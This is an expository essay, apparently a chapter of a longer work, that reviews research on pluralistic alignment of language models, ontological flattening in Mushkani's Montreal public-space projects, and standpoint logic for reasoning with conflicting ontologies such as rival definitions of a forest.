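In political science, the Overton window is the range of ideas that the public considers acceptable. If *W*(*x*) is the set of reasonable answers to a question *x*, a model *M* is Overton-pluralistic when *M*(*x*) = *W*(*x*).

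Someone has to decide which answers are reasonable, which perspectives a user may choose, and which population the model should match. Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge all three problems. They also warn that a broad label such as "tenant" can stereotype the people it describes.

"Tom isn't part of her household" is one of the reasonable answers about Maria, so in principle an Overton-pluralistic model would mention it. But the roadmap suggests finding the range of answers by surveying people and grouping their responses. If the survey says Maria belongs to a household with an income of 2,100, respondents can disagree about whether to pay her, but few will think to ask who earned the money. The model would then learn a wide range of opinions about paying her, but few about whether Tom belongs to her household, because the survey already counted him as part of it.

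Researchers still use the three definitions. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a way to train even a small model to present several perspectives. An October survey, *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), says developers should state whose judgments define success, such as those of a whole country or one group within it. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) shows a limit of judging a model by its answers alone. In one of the areas it studied, models were about equally accurate even though they differed greatly in how well they followed an organisation's way of deciding.

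### Steering a model by a list of values

*VALUEFLOW* (Kim, Hyeon and colleagues, 2026) extends steerable pluralism by letting a user specify how strongly a model should express a value. Its 32 values come from Schwartz's basic values, the moral foundations, a list of duties and a list of rights.

To measure strength, they first asked language models to rate texts from −10 (strongly opposes the value) to 10 (strongly supports it). The models often disagreed even about whether a text supported a value or opposed it, with a disagreement rate of 48%. Asking which of two texts supported the value more reduced this to 29%. A statistical model then turned the comparisons into scores. If two texts have strengths θ₁ and θ₂, the probability that the first wins is

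*e*^θ₁ / (*e*^θ₁ + *e*^θ₂)

For example, a text that is stronger by 1 should win about 73% of the time. The researchers rescaled these strengths to run from −10 to 10. They could then score a new answer by having a model rank it among texts with known scores.

The study tested ten models, including GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and Grok 4, on 500 prompts. A typical instruction was to respond as someone who "strongly values" or "slightly rejects" something. Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash changed their answers a lot, while Claude 4 Sonnet and Phi-4 changed theirs little, especially when told to reject a value. Some values were harder to adjust than others. Conformity hardly moved in either direction, and hedonism was easier to increase than to reduce.

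When the researchers set five values at once, the one with the strongest positive setting largely determined the result. If universalism was at its highest setting and benevolence at its lowest, benevolence usually ended up close to neutral. The models therefore had trouble portraying someone who cares deeply about humanity but not about friends and family.

Kim and colleagues also built value profiles of 22 demographic groups from a small part of an opinion survey, and used them to predict each group's most common answers. Compared with naming only the group, the profiles raised average accuracy by 2.3 to 4.5 percentage points in the three models tested. Phi-4's accuracy for religious groups rose from 44.5% to 57.4%, but GLM-4's accuracy for regions fell from 62.5% to 58.7%.

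A user of this system can turn each value up or down but can't change the list of values. The way the researchers labelled their texts makes gaps in the list hard to notice. Seven language models voted on which category each text belonged to, moving from general categories to specific ones. If there was no clear winner, they voted again with "neutral" as an option, and a text that most of them called neutral was not classified further. A statement about a duty to a river as one's relative might be labelled neutral because no category fitted it, and would then look the same as a statement with no moral content.

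Researchers can extend the list, as Kim and colleagues did when they extended their method to Buddhist values and to Chinese, Korean and Arabic. But a user who thought the Buddhist categories were wrong would have no setting for recording that objection.

### What a chatbot takes a tree to be

Some assumptions are not on any list. Stanford News (2025) describes how Nava Haghighi, a computer scientist at Stanford, asked ChatGPT for a picture of a tree and got a single trunk with sprawling branches. She had pictured a tree with roots. She tried adding that she was from Iran and tried asking in Persian, but roots appeared only when she began her request with "everything in the world is connected".

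The pictures illustrate a default but do not show how strong it is, because an image generator can produce a different picture each time. Most photographs of trees also leave out the roots because they are underground, so the default may reflect what is visible above ground more than what anyone believes about trees. Still, only a user who already thought of trees as connected to other things would have had a reason to write the last prompt.

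Haghighi and her colleagues also questioned four chatbots: GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Microsoft Copilot and Google Bard. When asked what a human is, Bard replied that there was no single accepted answer. Yet all four treated humans as biological individuals, and Bard described them as interconnected beings only when asked about other philosophies. The chatbots also divided Western philosophy into detailed schools but put other traditions under broad headings such as "Indigenous ontologies". This resembles the problem at Maria's office, because a chatbot can say that people disagree and still organise the disagreement in one tradition's terms.

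The team then examined the design of a simulation in which language models play the residents of a town. The residents recall events according to relevance, recency and importance. Breakfast scores low on importance and a romantic breakup scores high, which reflects an assumption about what matters in a life.

All four chatbots are now several generations old, and nobody seems to have published a repeat of the study with current models. Newer research offers one possible reason why changing the language may not change the assumptions. *Beyond Instrumental and Substitutive Paradigms* (2026) cites studies that found models use largely the same neurons for a concept in different languages and reason in a shared space centred on English. Those studies concern text, so they may not explain the pictures.

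Haghighi and her colleagues recommend four orientations for designers: pluralism, groundedness, liveliness and enactment. For a program that draws trees, pluralism could mean offering several ideas of a tree, and groundedness could mean asking which trees the user has lived among. Liveliness would mean letting those ideas change over time, and enactment would mean paying attention to what people do with the pictures. These orientations help designers notice assumptions but don't specify who can change them.

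### When a category flattens a meaning

Rashid Mushkani makes that the main question. Mushkani (2026), in *AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses*, separates outcome pluralism, which concerns the variety of a system's answers, from procedural pluralism, which concerns who has authority over its categories, evidence and revisions. A system can have a lot of the first and none of the second. Its users may then encounter ontological flattening, for which he sets four conditions:

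1. The original concept is contested, or its meaning depends on context or history.
2. The AI system fixes it as a restricted category, measurement, rule for combining judgments, or target for a test.
3. The system erases disagreement, uncertainty or context, treats it as noise, or makes it unavailable to later users.
4. The people affected have no meaningful way to contest or revise the choice.

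Suppose a city uses AI to map which of its squares are accessible. The map could have several different faults, or none:

| Diagnosis | What it would look like on the map |
|---|---|
| Bias | The system recognises ramps in rich districts and misses them in poor ones. |
| Measurement error | The system counts ramps to measure whether wheelchair users can get in, but the ramps are icy all winter. |
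| Ontological flattening | "Accessible" means "has a ramp". People who find the noise unbearable objected, but the map does not record this and they cannot get the definition changed. |
| Legitimate abstraction | The map is labelled "ramps", explains why it shows only ramps, records the objection and has a procedure for revising the category. |

Better data could correct the bias, and a winter survey the measurement, but neither would help the people who object to the noise, because the map would still be accurate by its own definition. The concept therefore covers a problem beyond the biases that Keet found in hand-built ontologies.

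Oddly, the fourth condition means that two cities could publish identical maps with identical definitions, and only the one without an appeals procedure would have flattened anything. The term therefore describes how people govern a category as well as what the category leaves out. This suits auditors, who can check for an appeals procedure more easily than they can measure lost meaning. The condition needs the word "meaningful" because a city could otherwise escape the diagnosis by creating a procedure that never changes anything.

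Mushkani illustrates the concept with three projects about public spaces in Montreal. He led all three and chose them partly because the materials were available. He says they motivate his argument but do not validate it.

### Six criteria for a public square

In the first project, *LIVS*, Mushkani, Nayak and colleagues (2025) worked with 30 community organisations for two years to improve an image generator's pictures of public spaces. Workshop participants proposed 634 concepts for inclusive design, such as lighting, seating and multilingual signs. The team and the participants merged these into 35, then six: accessibility, safety, comfort, invitingness, inclusivity and diversity.

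Annotators then compared pairs of images on three of the six criteria, chosen at random for each pair. For each criterion, they moved a slider towards the image they preferred or left it in the middle. This produced 37,710 comparisons of 13,462 images. The training method, direct preference optimisation, needs one preferred image in each pair, so the researchers took a majority vote across the criteria and excluded neutral ratings.

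Suppose an annotator compares a square with steps to one with a ramp. She finds the steps more comfortable to sit on and more inviting, but prefers the ramp for accessibility. The steps win on two of the three criteria, so the model learns that the square with steps is better. Her accessibility judgment stays in the dataset but has no effect on that training example.

In 2,200 new comparisons, annotators preferred the retrained model about 700 times, preferred the original about 300 times, and were neutral about 1,100 times. The retrained model won 70% of the comparisons that had a winner, so the training worked. The retrained model produced clearer paths and seating, but did not reliably add ramps, tactile paving or multilingual signs. Majority voting may have contributed to these omissions, but image generators also struggle with small details, and the experiment cannot separate the two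 causes.

The neutral ratings are just as hard to interpret. An annotator might leave the slider in the middle because the images look alike, because each is better in a different way, or because inclusivity can't be judged from a picture. *The urban right to AI* (2026), a dissertation that covers the project, treats neutrality as a result worth keeping for analysis. The dataset keeps the neutral ratings, but the trained model learned nothing from them.

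Two annotators who joined after the workshops showed no clear preference for the retrained model, while most of the others favoured it to some extent. Two people are too few to support a conclusion, but the six criteria may have made most sense to the people who helped write them.

### Sixty places and a map of the city

The second project, *Street Review* (Mushkani and Koseki, 2025), began with interviews of 28 residents. Twelve of them then rated 20 streets for accessibility, aesthetics, practicality and inclusivity. They judged three points on each street from two photographs per point, which gave 60 rated locations. The researchers took about 250 images at each location, gave each image its location's ratings, and trained a model on the resulting 15,000 images. They then used the model to score about 45,000 street images from across the city.

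The model predicts separate ratings for six groups, including young women, elderly men and people with limited mobility, and in that sense its output is pluralistic. But only two of the 28 people interviewed had limited mobility. The map of how accessible that group finds Montreal therefore extends the judgments of at most two people to 45,000 images.

The model also uses the same inputs for all six groups. The researchers kept the computer's labels for things like pavements, buildings and vegetation, and discarded its labels for people and vehicles. But LGBTQ+ residents had talked in their interviews about nightlife and signs of acceptance. Because the model receives no label for people, a street's evening crowd can hardly raise its rating for inclusiveness.

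In the residents' own ratings, inclusivity correlated about equally with accessibility (0.55) and aesthetics (0.54). In the model's predictions, it correlated more strongly with aesthetics (0.64) than with accessibility (0.51). Mushkani and Koseki conclude that the model gives more weight to aesthetics. The figures are consistent with that, but they come from different sets of streets, and attractive streets may be more inclusive in the larger set. Comparing the ratings and predictions for the same 60 locations would be a fairer test.

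On test images, the model accounted for 89% of the variation in ratings. This is little evidence of how well it would perform on unfamiliar streets if the training images included other views of the same places. The researchers say they divided the images to prevent this, but in his 2026 article Mushkani declines to treat the result as evidence that the model generalises.

### A consensus of two people

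Mushkani (2025), in *Do Vision-Language Models See Urban Scenes as People Do?*, used 100 scenes of Montreal, half photographs and half synthetic. Twelve people from seven community organisations filled in 230 forms about the scenes, with 30 fixed questions on subjects from vegetation to overall impression. Seven AI models answered the same questions. Averaged over all the questions, their scores for matching the human consensus ranged from 0.16 for Llama 4 Maverick to 0.31 for Claude Sonnet, where 1 would be a perfect match.

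The word "consensus" is too strong here, because each scene had only one to three annotators. For single-answer questions, the benchmark used the majority's choice and excluded ties. When a scene had two annotators, any disagreement between them was a tie and was left out of the score. For multiple-answer questions, the benchmark kept every option that at least half of the annotators chose, so with two annotators, an option that only one of them chose became part of the consensus.

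Annotators agreed most about visible things, such as whether a scene contained people or seating, and the models generally did better on the questions where annotators agreed. On some questions, annotators agreed less often than they would have by chance. A newer model might recognise more benches, but no model can be right about a question that has no common answer. The benchmark reports how much annotators agreed on each question, and Mushkani argues that developers should show this figure beside a model's score.

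None of the three projects clearly meets all four conditions for flattening. Their articles explain how the researchers chose or combined the labels, and all three report at least some of the disagreement. The projects better illustrate the second and third conditions, in which a method narrows a concept and drops dissent. They provide less evidence about the fourth, because residents took part in all of them and the articles include little about what happened when someone wanted to change a category.

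### Auditing who may change the categories

Mushkani proposes an audit called Pluralistic Lifecycle Governance to investigate the fourth condition. The auditor collects documents such as label definitions, instructions to annotators and records of complaints. She uses them to assess five dimensions and records one of four evidence states for each. "Documented" means the documents show both a process and the authority behind it. "Partially documented" means people took part but their authority or the means of revision is incomplete. "Absent" means expected documents do not exist, and "unknown" means she cannot tell. The audit produces no total score, and auditors who disagree record their disagreement.

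An auditor who had only the published *LIVS* article might reach these findings about the image project:

| Dimension | What the auditor asks | Evidence | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ontological openness | Can people contest the categories? | Participants helped to reduce 634 concepts to six; the article describes no way to reopen the list | partially documented |
| Epistemic inclusion | Whose knowledge counts? | Thirty organisations, paid participants and an accessible website | documented |
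| Procedural authority | Do participants have power or only a voice? | They helped to choose the criteria; the article mentions no veto or appeal | partially documented |
| Evaluation pluralism | Do the results preserve disagreement? | The article reports neutral ratings and results for each criterion; training used majority votes | partially documented |
| Lifecycle accountability | Who is responsible after release? | The dataset is available to researchers; the article gives no schedule for reviewing the criteria | unknown |

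The last entry is "unknown" because the team may have a review procedure that the article does not mention. An auditor with access to the project's files could change it to "documented" or "absent".

The audit's most useful feature is that it separates epistemic inclusion from procedural authority. A workshop can collect everyone's experience and still leave every decision to the organisers. Mushkani therefore distinguishes several degrees of power, including being consulted, helping to design the categories, being able to stop a release, and having a right of appeal that a named person must answer. The same distinction applies to *MoReBench*, where the philosophers who wrote the criteria for moral reasoning had authority over them, but someone whose moral tradition they omitted did not.

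The audit is untested. Mushkani reports no evidence that different auditors would reach the same findings, or that using the audit improves any system. The audit also has five fixed dimensions of its own, so people affected by it would need a way to contest those too.

### Cost, deadlock and equal standing

Participation takes time. In the image project, 18 annotators made 42,235 comparisons before the researchers cleaned the data, or about 2,300 each. Mushkani accepts that such work can become a burden and says the requirements should be proportionate, with payment, translation and limits on what organisers ask people to decide. *Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation* (2026) points out that governance frameworks rarely provide ways to bind community input to changes in a system. A project could therefore pay for years of workshops without giving participants any influence.

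One way to reduce the burden is to reserve human review for changes that matter. *Contestable Agents for Data Governance* (2026), which concerns AI agents that label company data, says that requiring a person to approve every correction may cause delays. It suggests that a system could correct spelling mistakes automatically, as long as the class stays the same and someone can reverse the edit. Under that rule, a clerk at Maria's office could fix a misspelt street name without a meeting, but changing *Member* from an address to a budget would require a review.

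Another objection is that a category everyone can contest may never be settled. Mushkani replies that institutions can act on a provisional consensus: they make a decision, give public reasons, record dissent and state what would reopen the question. This is a good answer for a new map or dataset. It is harder to apply to benefits, because if the office changes its definition in June, a family that applied in May and an identical family that applied in July may receive different decisions. The office would then have to reopen old claims or explain the inequality.

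The rules for reopening a question also determine who can reopen it. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) proposes that each participant may challenge three statements per round, with a slightly higher limit for underrepresented groups, and that participants can force a reconsideration if, for example, 20% of them support it. Among the 28 residents interviewed for the street project, that would take six people, so the two with limited mobility could not do it alone. *Prompt Commons* (2025) studies a different rule for a shared collection of prompts. An organisation that represents a minority can flag a harmful output, which suspends the prompt until a review, with a right of appeal. This rule protects small groups better but makes it easier to cause delay, which a deadline for the review would limit.

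Some people may use such powers to exclude others. A residents' group, for example, might ask for a definition of safety that counts a square as unsafe when homeless people are there. Mushkani would reject that definition because he excludes categories that deny others equal standing, erase their legal rights or enable targeted harm. He would also require anyone who excludes a view to identify it, give reasons, say who decided, preserve the dissent where that is safe, and allow an appeal.

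A critic could point out that "equal standing" is itself a contested concept that somebody has fixed, and the roadmap has the same difficulty with "reasonable" answers. But the residents' group is in a weak position to complain, since its own claim to be heard depends on the equal standing it would deny to others. This answer is less convincing when both sides appeal to equality. If a religious organisation asks for women-only seating in a public square, some women may say that they cannot use the square without it, and others that it treats them as a problem to be kept apart. Mushkani's procedure would require the city to give its reasons and hear an appeal, but the city would still have to decide which view, if either, denies women equal standing.

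## Reasoning with several conflicting ontologies at once

If a city keeps two definitions because its residents could not agree on one, its software has to reason with both. Loading them into one ontology can produce a contradiction from which every statement follows, as it did with the two definitions of Maria's household. Engineers usually avoid this by dropping an axiom or giving each side its own copy of the disputed terms, but both methods have drawbacks for an auditor.

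### Two definitions of a forest

Gómez Álvarez, Rudolph and Strass (2022), in *How to Agree to Disagree*, compare the two methods on a small example. People who map land cover define a forest by its trees, as an ecosystem with at least 20% tree cover on at least half a hectare of land. People who map land use define it by its purpose, as a connected area of land that somebody uses as forest, for instance for logging. Slightly simplified, the axioms are:

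Land cover: Forest ≡ ForestEcosystem ⊓ ∃hasLand.HalfHectare

Land use: Forest ≡ ForestUse ⊓ Connected

Both: Land ⊓ Ecosystem ⊑ ⊥

Every forest ecosystem is an ecosystem, and everything in the class *ForestUse* is land. The last axiom, that nothing is both land and an ecosystem, comes from the upper ontology BFO, which both sources follow in the example.

Suppose a woodland *e* meets the first definition and grows on a parcel of city land *l* that meets the second. If an engineer loads everything into one ontology, the first definition makes *e* a forest, and the second then makes it land. But *e* is also an ecosystem, so the ontology is inconsistent.

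The engineer could drop the axiom that separates land from ecosystems. This would remove the contradiction, but *e* and *l* would then both be forests, and each would have to satisfy both definitions. A program that lists forests by name would return two, although each source contains only one. The reasoner would also infer that the parcel *l* is an ecosystem and has at least half a hectare of land of its own, which neither source supports.

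The merged ontology can also produce worse errors. People who map land use still count a parcel as forest after loggers have temporarily cleared it, because its purpose has not changed. But in the merged ontology, every forest has at least 20% tree cover, so the reasoner would conclude that the cleared parcel does too. Conversely, people who map land cover count separate patches as one forest if they are close enough to form one ecosystem, but the merged ontology would entail that the patches are connected.

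If the engineer keeps the axiom and duplicates the terms instead, the ontology needs one class for forests by cover and another for forests by use. Both sources also treat broadleaf, needleleaf and tropical forests as kinds of forest, so those classes need copies too, and four terms become eight. This avoids false conclusions, but nothing in the ontology connects the two sets of terms, so someone looking for tropical forests has to know to search both classes.

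Gómez Álvarez, Rudolph and Strass warn in *Pushing the Boundaries of Tractable Multiperspective Reasoning* (2023) that merging ontologies also encourages builders to include few axioms. Such ontologies avoid conflicts wherever people use them but support fewer conclusions.

### Unequivocal and conceivable

Standpoint logic, which dates from 2021, keeps both definitions of a forest and labels each with its point of view. The land cover (LC) definition becomes □LC[Forest ≡ …], or "according to LC, it is unequivocal that a forest is …". The land use definition is labelled LU.

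The meaning of these labels comes from supervaluationism, a philosophical theory of vague words. People can make "tall" exact by setting the cutoff at 180 or 185 centimetres, and both cutoffs are acceptable. Lyon and Gómez Álvarez (2022), in *Automating Reasoning with Standpoint Logic via Nested Sequents*, define a precisification as a complete and consistent way of describing a situation in a given vocabulary. It makes every term exact at once. A standpoint is the set of precisifications that somebody with a given point of view would accept.

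Formally, a model has a set Δ of things and a set Π of precisifications. A function σ gives each standpoint *s* its set of precisifications, σ(*s*) ⊆ Π, and a function γ gives each precisification an ordinary model over the things in Δ. The main expressions are:

| Expression | Reading | True if |
|---|---|---|
| □s[φ] | according to *s*, φ is unequivocal | φ is true in every precisification in σ(*s*) |
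| ◇s[φ] | according to *s*, φ is conceivable | φ is true in at least one precisification in σ(*s*) |
| □∗[φ] | φ is unequivocal for everyone | φ is true in every precisification in Π, since σ(∗) = Π |
| *s* ≼ *t* | *s* is a sharper version of *t* | σ(*s*) ⊆ σ(*t*) |
| ℐs[φ] | according to *s*, φ is indeterminate | ◇s[φ] and ◇s[¬φ] are both true |

The symbol ∗ denotes the universal standpoint, which contains all the precisifications. Sharpening lets one standpoint inherit axioms from another. In the forest example, LC ≼ BFO and LU ≼ BFO give both sources the axiom that separates land from ecosystems, so it only has to be written once.

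A standpoint can also be undecided. Suppose some people who map land cover would accept either 20% or 25% tree cover as the threshold for a forest, and a wood has 22%. The wood is a forest in one of their precisifications and not in the other, so they find it conceivable that it is a forest, and also conceivable that it isn't.

The two definitions no longer produce a general contradiction because consistency is required only within each precisification. No precisification can satisfy both definitions while *e* and *l* are as described, so LC and LU share no precisifications. A reasoner can also derive this and report that the two views are incompatible.

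In the 2022 version, a standpoint has no precisifications if its own axioms contradict each other. Every statement is then unequivocal for that standpoint, because there is no precisification in which the statement could fail. Engineers need to prevent this by requiring each standpoint to have at least one precisification, so that the reasoner reports a contradiction instead.

### One city and two forests

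Both sources agree that the parcel *l* is in the city, and that anything whose land lies in a place is itself in that place. The reasoner can then derive a joint conclusion:

1. According to LC, *e* is a forest, because it is a forest ecosystem with more than half a hectare of land.
2. The land of *e* is *l*, which is in the city, so *e* is in the city.
3. According to LU, *l* is a forest, because it is a connected area with a forest use, and it is in the city.
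4. So it is unequivocal for LC ∪ LU, the combination of both standpoints, that the city contains a forest.

This conclusion follows from both sources, although the word "forest" never refers to the same thing in both. Sunstein described similar agreements between judges with different theories. The agreement may be fragile. If loggers cleared the parcel without changing its official use, the conclusion would still follow for LU but not for LC. An auditor should therefore ask for the derivation on each view as well as the shared result.

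Gómez Álvarez and colleagues describe three kinds of question that people can put to such an ontology:

| Question | Answer in the forest example |
|---|---|
| What is undisputed? | No forest is land with an urban use. |
| What holds on one view? | According to LC, *e* is a forest and *l* is not. |
| Where do the views part? | It is indeterminate for ∗ whether *e* is a forest, and also whether *l* is. |

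The first answer needs two more axioms. One makes forest use and urban use separate kinds of land use, and the other limits the precisifications to those of LC and LU. The answer again holds in both for different reasons. According to LC, a forest isn't land at all, so it can't be urban land. According to LU, it is land, but with a different use.

The reasoner can sometimes work out who must hold an unattributed opinion. Suppose the records show only that somebody finds it conceivable that *f* is a forest made of separate patches. LU requires a forest to be connected, so the opinion must belong to LC. The reasoner can then infer that LC finds it conceivable that *f* is a forest ecosystem. This inference depends on the assumption that only LU and LC have a view.

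With many standpoints, an auditor also needs to know which of them produced a disagreement. Lyon and Gómez Álvarez developed a method that supplies either a proof of a conclusion or a counter-model, a specific arrangement in which the conclusion fails. Their example has three views of colour. In the common-sense view, nothing is both blue and green. A house painter's view inherits this and adds that teal is green. In a colour model from the fine arts, teal is both blue and green. If a wall is teal in all three views, and a further axiom states that whatever is teal in the artists' view is green in the common-sense view, then the wall is green in all three, but it is indeterminate whether it is blue. The proof shows that the wall is blue in the artists' view and not blue in the other two.

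### Running the logic on ordinary software

A program that reasons with standpoints must first determine whether a set of statements has any model, a problem called satisfiability. For propositional standpoint logic, whose basic statements contain no classes or relations, this problem is NP-complete, which means that no known method is fast in every case, but a program can check a proposed solution quickly. Satisfiability is also NP-complete for ordinary propositional logic, so adding standpoints does not move the problem into a harder class. For related logics that represent the beliefs of several agents, it is PSPACE-complete, which most computer scientists think is harder.

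Standpoint logic stays easier because a program never has to consider many precisifications. For example, one precisification in which *e* is a forest is enough to make it true that LC finds it conceivable that *e* is a forest. Gómez Álvarez and colleagues proved that if a sentential formula (one in which □ and ◇ apply only to complete statements) has a model, it has one with no more precisifications than the formula has parts.

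The result lets engineers translate standpoint logic into ordinary OWL 2. If three precisifications are enough, the translation replaces the class *Forest* with *Forest_0*, *Forest_1* and *Forest_2*, and adds markers that record which precisification belongs to which standpoint. A statement labelled □LC then becomes a list of conditions, one for each precisification. The first is that if precisification 0 belongs to LC, the statement holds for the classes numbered 0. The software duplicates terms, as an engineer might do by hand, but users still write "Forest" and the copies stay connected.

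*Automated reasoning support for Standpoint-OWL 2* (Emmrich, Gómez Álvarez and Strass, 2023) describes a command-line program for this. The user adds standpoint labels to an ontology in its annotations, the fields that usually hold comments. The program translates the labelled ontology into ordinary OWL 2, which an existing reasoner such as HermiT can process. To answer a query, the program adds the query's negation to the ontology and translates the result. If the reasoner finds a contradiction, the query follows from the ontology. The program can also import a whole ontology and label its subclass and equivalence axioms with one standpoint, which would save an auditor much of the labelling.

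Emmrich and colleagues admit that the labels are not user-friendly and take a long time to write. They planned a plug-in for Protégé, a common ontology editor. The program also can't label rules that chain relations together, such as the rule that a forest is wherever its land is, so those rules have to hold for every source. Standpoints do not change the complexity class, but the extra copies still take time to process. The 2022 article left speed tests on large ontologies for later.

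### Connecting one side's categories to the other's

The restriction to complete statements rules out some useful connections between views. An auditor might want to write that every forest under LU either belongs to a forest under LC or has been cleared. This sentence applies the labels to classes inside a statement, so it is not sentential. If such sentences are allowed without restriction, some of them are true only in models with infinitely many precisifications, and the translation no longer works.

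The 2023 article by Gómez Álvarez and colleagues allows labels on classes but requires a simpler language for the axioms, without "or" and "not" for classes. With this restriction, reasoning time grows only polynomially with the size of the ontology. The language is in the same family as the one used for SNOMED CT, the largest health-care ontology, so the method may suit medical records.

In their example, a hospital uses "tumour" for a process in which abnormal cells multiply, and a laboratory uses it for a lump of tissue. Both inherit an axiom that no tissue is a process. A further axiom connects the two uses: if the laboratory finds it conceivable that something is a tumour, then for the hospital it is unequivocally tissue with a tumour process. When the laboratory suspects a tumour in part of a patient's colon, the reasoner attributes the process to that part, then to the colon and then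 to the patient. It concludes that the patient has high priority in the hospital's emergency department.

An auditor should look closely at the connecting axiom, because it makes the hospital treat as certain a tumour that the laboratory only suspects. The hospital already gives high priority to patients who conceivably have a tumour. A weaker axiom that made the tumour only conceivable to the hospital would apparently have produced the same priority without putting a diagnosis in the patient's file.

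### Rules with exceptions

The axioms so far allow no exceptions, but many experts reason from what is usually true. *Non-Monotonic S4F Standpoint Logic (Extended Version with Proofs)* (Gorczyca and Strass, 2025) lets each standpoint have default rules of the form "if *A*, and nothing rules out *B*, conclude *C*". A program can withdraw such a conclusion when given new information.

Their example concerns polycystic ovary syndrome (PCOS), a hormonal condition that medical bodies define by different sets of symptoms. An ontology could label those definitions in the same way as the definitions of a forest. The example itself is about rival diagnoses. One medical community usually attributes ovulation disorders to PCOS. Another usually attributes them to functional hypothalamic amenorrhea (FHA), unless the patient is pregnant. Both accept that hormone therapy is the first treatment for PCOS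 and that doctors should avoid it for FHA. The program reaches these conclusions:

| What the file contains | First community | Second community |
|---|---|---|
| an ovulation disorder | PCOS, so hormone therapy | FHA, so no hormone therapy |
| an ovulation disorder and a pregnancy | PCOS, so hormone therapy | no diagnosis |

Without the labels, ordinary default logic would produce two alternative sets of conclusions but would not record which community each came from. Standpoint logic with strict rules would record this, but the second community could not reach its diagnosis until someone entered that the patient was not pregnant.

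In the bottom row, an auditor could also find that the first community still concludes that a pregnant patient should have hormone therapy, because its rule has no exception for pregnancy. That may be a real difference of opinion, or an engineer may have forgotten to enter an exception that any doctor would make. The auditor would have to ask the doctors which it is.

*Standpoint Logics with Defeasible Beliefs* (Leisegang, Meyer and Rudolph, 2026) uses a different theory of exceptions, based on statements of the form "*A* typically implies *B*". Its example is a nineteenth-century American court case over whether tomatoes were vegetables or fruits, which could be imported tax-free. From a botanical standpoint, tomatoes are fruits and all fruits are vegetables. From a culinary standpoint, vegetables are savoury, fruits are sweet, tomatoes are typically savoury, and fruits are typically not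 vegetables.

Whether we can infer that tomatoes are typically not fruits from the culinary standpoint depends on the method of inference. The most cautious method does not support this conclusion, because tomatoes might be among the exceptional crops that are both fruits and vegetables. Rational closure, a bolder method, does support it, because it treats things as being as typical as the axioms allow. An auditor who reports what follows from a standpoint with rules about what is typical therefore has to name the method too.

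Neither extension moves reasoning into a harder complexity class than the same kind of reasoning without standpoints. Default reasoning is thought to be harder than NP-complete problems, with or without standpoints. Gorczyca and Strass have published a working implementation.

### Contexts, bridges and arguments

Computer scientists had other ways to keep conflicting views apart long before 2021. John McCarthy proposed a logic in which contexts are objects that people can make statements about. In his notation, ist(*c*, *p*) means that *p* is true in the context *c*. Cyc's microtheories are a closely related idea.

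With a context logic, an auditor could record that a timber company wrote one definition of a forest and a ministry wrote another, then ask what is true in every context that a ministry wrote. Standpoint logic can name points of view but cannot describe them or generalise about them. Gómez Álvarez and colleagues recommend it when nobody can describe the contexts formally, or when people care more about what a view contains than about where it came from. Standpoint logic also takes less computation. One description logic in McCarthy's style is 2ExpTime-complete, so its worst-case reasoning time grows doubly exponentially with the size of the ontology.

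Bridge rules connect ontologies that remain separate. For example, a rule could state that every forest in the land-use ontology corresponds to something wooded in the land-cover ontology. The two ontologies can contradict each other elsewhere, because only the conclusions named in the rules pass between them. This suits organisations that want to exchange some information while each keeps control of its own ontology. Standpoint logic, which can also simulate bridge rules, puts everything into one ontology. This is more convenient for an auditor who wants to ask a single question about all the views.

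Phan Minh Dung's argumentation frameworks, from 1995, leave out the content of the views and record only which arguments attack which. One way to evaluate a framework is to look for a stable set, in which no argument attacks another and which together attack every argument outside it. Suppose that at Maria's benefits office there are two arguments:

A: Tom lives at the address, so he belongs to the household.

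B: Tom does not share the budget, so he does not belong to it.

If A and B attack each other, there are two stable sets, one with only A and one with only B, and the framework gives no reason to prefer either. Suppose somebody then adds argument C, that the regulation defines a household by its budget. C attacks A and nothing attacks C, so the only stable set contains B and C. The framework can now choose between A and B, but a person still had to decide that the regulation defeats A.

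The logic of Gorczyca and Strass includes these frameworks as a special case, so each standpoint can have its own framework. The office and a tenants' union could then agree on the list of arguments but disagree about which arguments attack which others.

### Trying it on Maria's claim

The published examples described here concern forests, colours, tumours, infertility and tomatoes, and none of them is an audit of an AI system. Maria's claim suggests how one might work. Let A now be the standpoint that defines a household by its address, and B the standpoint that defines it by a shared budget:

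□A[Member ≡ Resident]

□B[Member ≡ Pooler]

□∗[Resident(tom)] and □∗[¬Pooler(tom)]

From these, a reasoner derives that Tom is a member according to A but not according to B. Everyone agrees that Maria lives at the address and pays into the budget, so her membership is undisputed if A and B are the only standpoints. An ordinary program could then add up the wages under each view and report that the claim fails under one and succeeds under the other.

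If a language model wrote that Tom lives at the address and therefore belongs to the household, the auditor could translate that step and test it against both standpoints. The step follows according to A, but its conclusion is false according to B, so she could report that the model had relied on A's definition without mentioning it. Her finding would depend on the translation being accurate, and she would not know whether the written step had caused the model's answer.

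### What people still have to decide

In standpoint logic, a name refers to the same individual in every precisification. This is no problem for Tom, since everyone knows who he is. But suppose two agencies disagree about whether two files concern the same woman. If each file has its own name for the woman it describes, the two names either always refer to one individual or always refer to different ones, whatever the precisification. The agencies can record their disagreement only by replacing identity with an ordinary relation, such as "has the same owner as".

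The engineer also has to decide how many things to name. In the forest example, the woodland *e* and the parcel *l* are separate individuals, so neither is classified as a forest in both sources. Another engineer might give the whole place one name, *f*, and classify it as an ecosystem under LC and as land under LU. Then *f* would be a forest in both sources. An auditor would therefore see the same two maps as a disagreement in one ontology and an agreement in the other.

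Somebody must also choose which standpoints to include, and what counts as undisputed depends on that choice. Leisegang and colleagues assume that there are no points of view besides those in the ontology, which they call a closed world assumption for standpoints. If a benefits office entered the views of two departments, and both held that lodgers typically belong to the household, a reasoner would infer that everyone thinks so. It would withdraw that conclusion only after somebody added the view of a tenants' union that disagreed.

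They defend the assumption because it lets the logic derive as much agreement as the available information allows. They also show how to remove it by adding a placeholder for unnamed standpoints that accept only what is known to be universal. The conclusion about lodgers then no longer follows. An auditor could insist on this placeholder whenever some affected people have not had a chance to state their view.

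A standpoint may also contain claims that none of its holders ever made. The conclusion that *l* is not a forest according to LC depends on the axiom that separates land from ecosystems, which LC inherits only because an engineer wrote LC ≼ BFO. Foresters who have never heard of BFO may have no opinion on that separation. Part of a disagreement attributed to them may therefore come from the upper ontology.

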